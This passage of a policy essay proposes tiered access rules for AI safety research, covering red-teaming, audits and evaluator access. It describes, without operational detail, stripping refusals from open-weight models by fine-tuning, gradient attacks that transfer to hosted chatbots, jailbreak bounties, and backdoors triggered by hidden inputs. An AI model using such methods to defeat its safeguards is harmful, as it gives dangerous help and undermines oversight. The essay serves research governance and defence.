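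The rule makes less sense for harmless uses of powerful systems. The leading chatbots are frontier systems, so they belong in Tier 3, which is for vetted organizations and purposes. A literal reading of the rule would stop a teenager from using one for homework.

The safety part of the fourth axis could also cause problems for small open models. If researchers have shown that a system's safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Hossain and colleagues overcame the safeguards of every small open-weight model they attacked. A strict regulator could therefore move a small research model from Tier 2 to Tier 3 and stop its developer from publishing the weights, even if the model could do little damage.

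Toh and Jain consider letting developers assign the tiers, which would be fast but unverified, or setting thresholds by law, which would be slow and coarse. They prefer that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each system. An international standards body would publish the criteria.

Those criteria still need a lot of work. The paper gives no numerical cutoffs between the tiers. It also rates breadth of access from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download) and lowers the maximum as a system becomes more capable or autonomous, but it doesn't specify by how much.

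Toh and Jain give red-teamers a separate class of access that spans Tiers 2 and 3, but they don't specify who qualifies for it, which methods it covers or what red-teamers may publish. They also don't explain how to handle a model like Kimi K3, which probably belongs in Tier 3 although anyone can download it. They accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

### Access that fits the question

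The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim she is checking. She can find out whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison just by asking it. But according to terms that thezvi quotes, one claim Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Prompting the finished model can't settle that, so Apollo also needs training data and versions of the model saved during training.

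Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. More of one can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, evaluators with little time can use output probabilities to get reliable estimates from fewer samples. Evaluators are often short of time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

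These substitutions have limits. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, is very hard to find by prompting, even with the whole training dataset.

Brundage and colleagues also consider how far readers of an audit must trust the company. An audit at their lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, relies heavily on the company's own statements and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors get grey-box access for months and rerun some of the company's tests themselves, for perhaps $1 million or more.

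Charnock and colleagues let the company choose the access level for each release. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the investigation if they found something worrying. An independent mediator would settle disputes over access.

In practice, the company still decides how much access assessors get. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it bases their access on "what each evaluation needs". But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In October 2026, METR proposed a clearer standard, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Both sides could at least compare an offer of access with that standard.

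Neither of these frameworks for evaluators and auditors has a level for a student with an ordinary account. Charnock and colleagues write about evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities with the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed-weight models and consider only part of their framework relevant to open ones.

Charnock and colleagues class observing some of a model's internal activations as grey-box access, but they leave activations out of their list for AL2, the grey-box level. A researcher who only wanted to read a few activations would therefore have to request AL3, which gives far more access than she needs, or negotiate an exception.

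### Five projects in three tiers

The sorting below is an illustration that no regulator or company uses. It borrows Toh and Jain's idea that a model's most dangerous ability should determine how carefully people treat it, but applies this to the results of research. From the two January papers it takes the idea of matching access to the question. Otherwise it follows existing rules and proposals as far as possible. It has three tiers of its own:

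- **Open:** The researcher needs no approval beyond the model's license or an ordinary account.
- **Registered:** She tells a university committee or another outside body in advance who she is, what she will do and how she will handle the results.
- **Vetted:** Someone checks her qualifications and has to approve the project before she starts.

| Project | Person | Method | Place | Results | Tier |
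|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on a small open-weight model | Anyone | Gradients | Her own computer | Publish | Open |
| Removing refusals from a near-frontier open-weight model to measure its biological capability | A team with biosecurity expertise | Fine-tuning, then test questions | An isolated machine with restricted access | Publish scores, withhold dangerous answers and altered weights | Registered |
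| Testing a hosted chatbot for political bias | Anyone with an account | Ordinary prompts | The provider's API | Publish | Open |
| Testing a hosted model's biological safeguards | An accepted bounty participant | Jailbreak prompts | The provider's bounty platform | Report privately under a nondisclosure agreement | Vetted |
| Trying the gradient attack on a hosted model | The student who developed it | A fixed batch of prompts, with safeguards on | The provider's API, from a registered account | Tell affected companies, then publish after a fix or 90 days | Registered |

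### Research on downloaded models

The student could run her gradient attack on Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose Apache 2.0 license lets her modify the model for any purpose. Computing gradients requires the weights, which she has. Toh and Jain would probably assign Tier 2 to a model offered to researchers, but its weights could still be open.

Suppose the model were as capable as GLM-5.3. She could still run the same experiment without asking anyone, because her copy would be no more connected to other people's systems than before. But a working attack could now do more harm to companies that host the model or build products on it. She would register her plan for handling the results and warn the main hosting companies before publishing, as security researchers do when a flaw affects several vendors.

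A team that wants to measure how well Kimi K3 can answer questions about dangerous biology has to get past its refusals, since the model may refuse questions it could answer. Moonshot AI's license permits the necessary fine-tuning. The team should also check, as Hossain and colleagues did, that the fine-tuning hasn't damaged the model's general ability, because such damage would make the model look less dangerous than it is. The model is too large for most university computers, so the team may have to rent the isolated machine.

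Registration seems sufficient for this project because removing refusals adds no biological knowledge to the public weights. A university committee would check where the team keeps the altered model and who can use it. The team would withhold dangerous answers, as even Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for looser nondisclosure agreements would require. Under the American policy on risky biology, researchers already declare in writing whether a project raises concerns. That policy mostly exempts purely computational work, so the university would have to apply this procedure voluntarily.

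Toh and Jain's scheme would be stricter, because it puts near-frontier models in Tier 3. Özcan and colleagues would also limit downloads to credentialed researchers if the model crossed a danger threshold. Both approaches would have to start before a model's release, so it is too late to apply either to Kimi K3.

The project would need vetting if the team also trained the model on new, unpublished data about dangerous viruses. The team might then create a model more dangerous than any the public has, and someone should decide whether the experiment is worth doing. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would control access to such data before the training began.

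### Research on hosted models

To test a chatbot for political bias, the student could ask the same questions about taxes or immigration many times, changing only the imaginary user's stated politics. The API is the right place for this because providers generally allow automated queries there, and the prompts don't bypass any safeguard. She can publish without notifying the company first, since readers can't use a finding of bias to attack anyone. Her main legal worry would be a clause like the one about reputational harm in Anthropic's consumer terms.

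Toh and Jain's highest-axis rule would still put a frontier chatbot in Tier 3, and the exception for red-teamers may not help a researcher who isn't attacking anything.

She might also want to check whether the model's internal signals, called activations, differ between conservative and liberal users, as Casper and colleagues suggested. Ordinary interfaces don't provide activations, so her project would need vetting and the company's approval. Her question would still be harmless, but activations can help someone reconstruct part of a model. She could avoid vetting by studying an open-weight model, though her findings might not apply to the chatbot.

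The vetted tier for biological safeguards follows OpenAI's bounty. Participants in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to find one prompt that made the model answer five safety questions without triggering moderation. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that OpenAI then made the program permanent. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2026) announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after July 27, so the program would no longer cover jailbreaks for OpenAI's other models.

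A bounty is a good way to test whether outsiders can defeat the safeguards, but a poor way to measure how much biological knowledge the model contains, because a participant who fails learns little about what the safeguards were blocking. Even AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' levels, gives evaluators a version without refusals and lets them switch off the classifiers. A team studying the model's knowledge would need an evaluator's agreement with the company.

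An applicant without an institution would find it harder to get in. In its *Bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked applicants for a name, an affiliation and a brief track record. Lacking an affiliation might not disqualify her, but OpenAI would decide how much it mattered. In the illustration she would still need vetting, because the answers are equally dangerous whoever gets them, but she could qualify in other ways. She might join an approved team, since Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits. She could also build a record in a public challenge open to anyone, like Anthropic's in February 2025.

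### Taking the attack to a hosted model

Attacks on open models sometimes work on hosted ones, so the student doesn't know how much harm she might do by publishing her gradient attack until somebody has tried it on hosted models. The major providers' terms forbid her to try it on theirs without authorization, but Muse Glimmer's license doesn't prevent her from publishing it immediately. She could therefore publish an attack that works on several leading chatbots without breaking any agreement.

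She could seek authorization by applying to a bounty, but OpenAI's biological program wouldn't cover an attack that makes a model write scam emails. If her attack did fit the program, she would have to find out whether the nondisclosure agreement covered the prompts she brought with her as well as what she learned from OpenAI's model. If it covered her prompts, joining the bounty could prevent her from publishing an experiment on Muse Glimmer that had needed no permission, or from warning a second company with the same weakness.

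Her safest option today is probably to send the companies the untested attack and let them try it. This doesn't break their terms, but it only works if someone reads the report, and xAI sent Barton-Cooper just an automated reply.

Toh and Jain argue that their tiers compartmentalize failures, because a safety failure in a Tier 1 system doesn't give anyone Tier 3 capability. An attack that transfers between models is an exception, because someone could develop it on a model that anyone may download and then use it to get dangerous help from a Tier 3 system. Charnock and colleagues' levels don't resolve this problem, because they cover an evaluator's access to a company's model but not what the evaluator may do with an attack developed elsewhere.

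In the illustration, the company hosting the model would set the limits of the test. A registered researcher could send a fixed batch of prompts with the company's safeguards on, and the company would promise not to suspend or sue her if she stayed within those limits. Any confidentiality agreement would cover only what she learned from the hosted model. She could still publish her work on Muse Glimmer but would withhold the working prompts until the affected companies had fixed the flaw or 90 days had passed, the usual period in Longpre and colleagues' proposed safe harbor.

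Brundage and colleagues recommend similarly protecting good-faith research from both lawsuits and account suspensions. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show afterward that she had met the conditions. That would suit the student, who can follow published rules more easily than she can show a long record.

The tier could depend on the questions she uses. If she asked for instructions for making a pathogen, she would need the same vetting as a bounty participant. If she instead gave the model a harmless rule, such as never mentioning a certain color, and used her attack to make the model break it, she would learn less about the company's safeguards. But she might still learn whether the attack transfers, and the company would have little reason to object.
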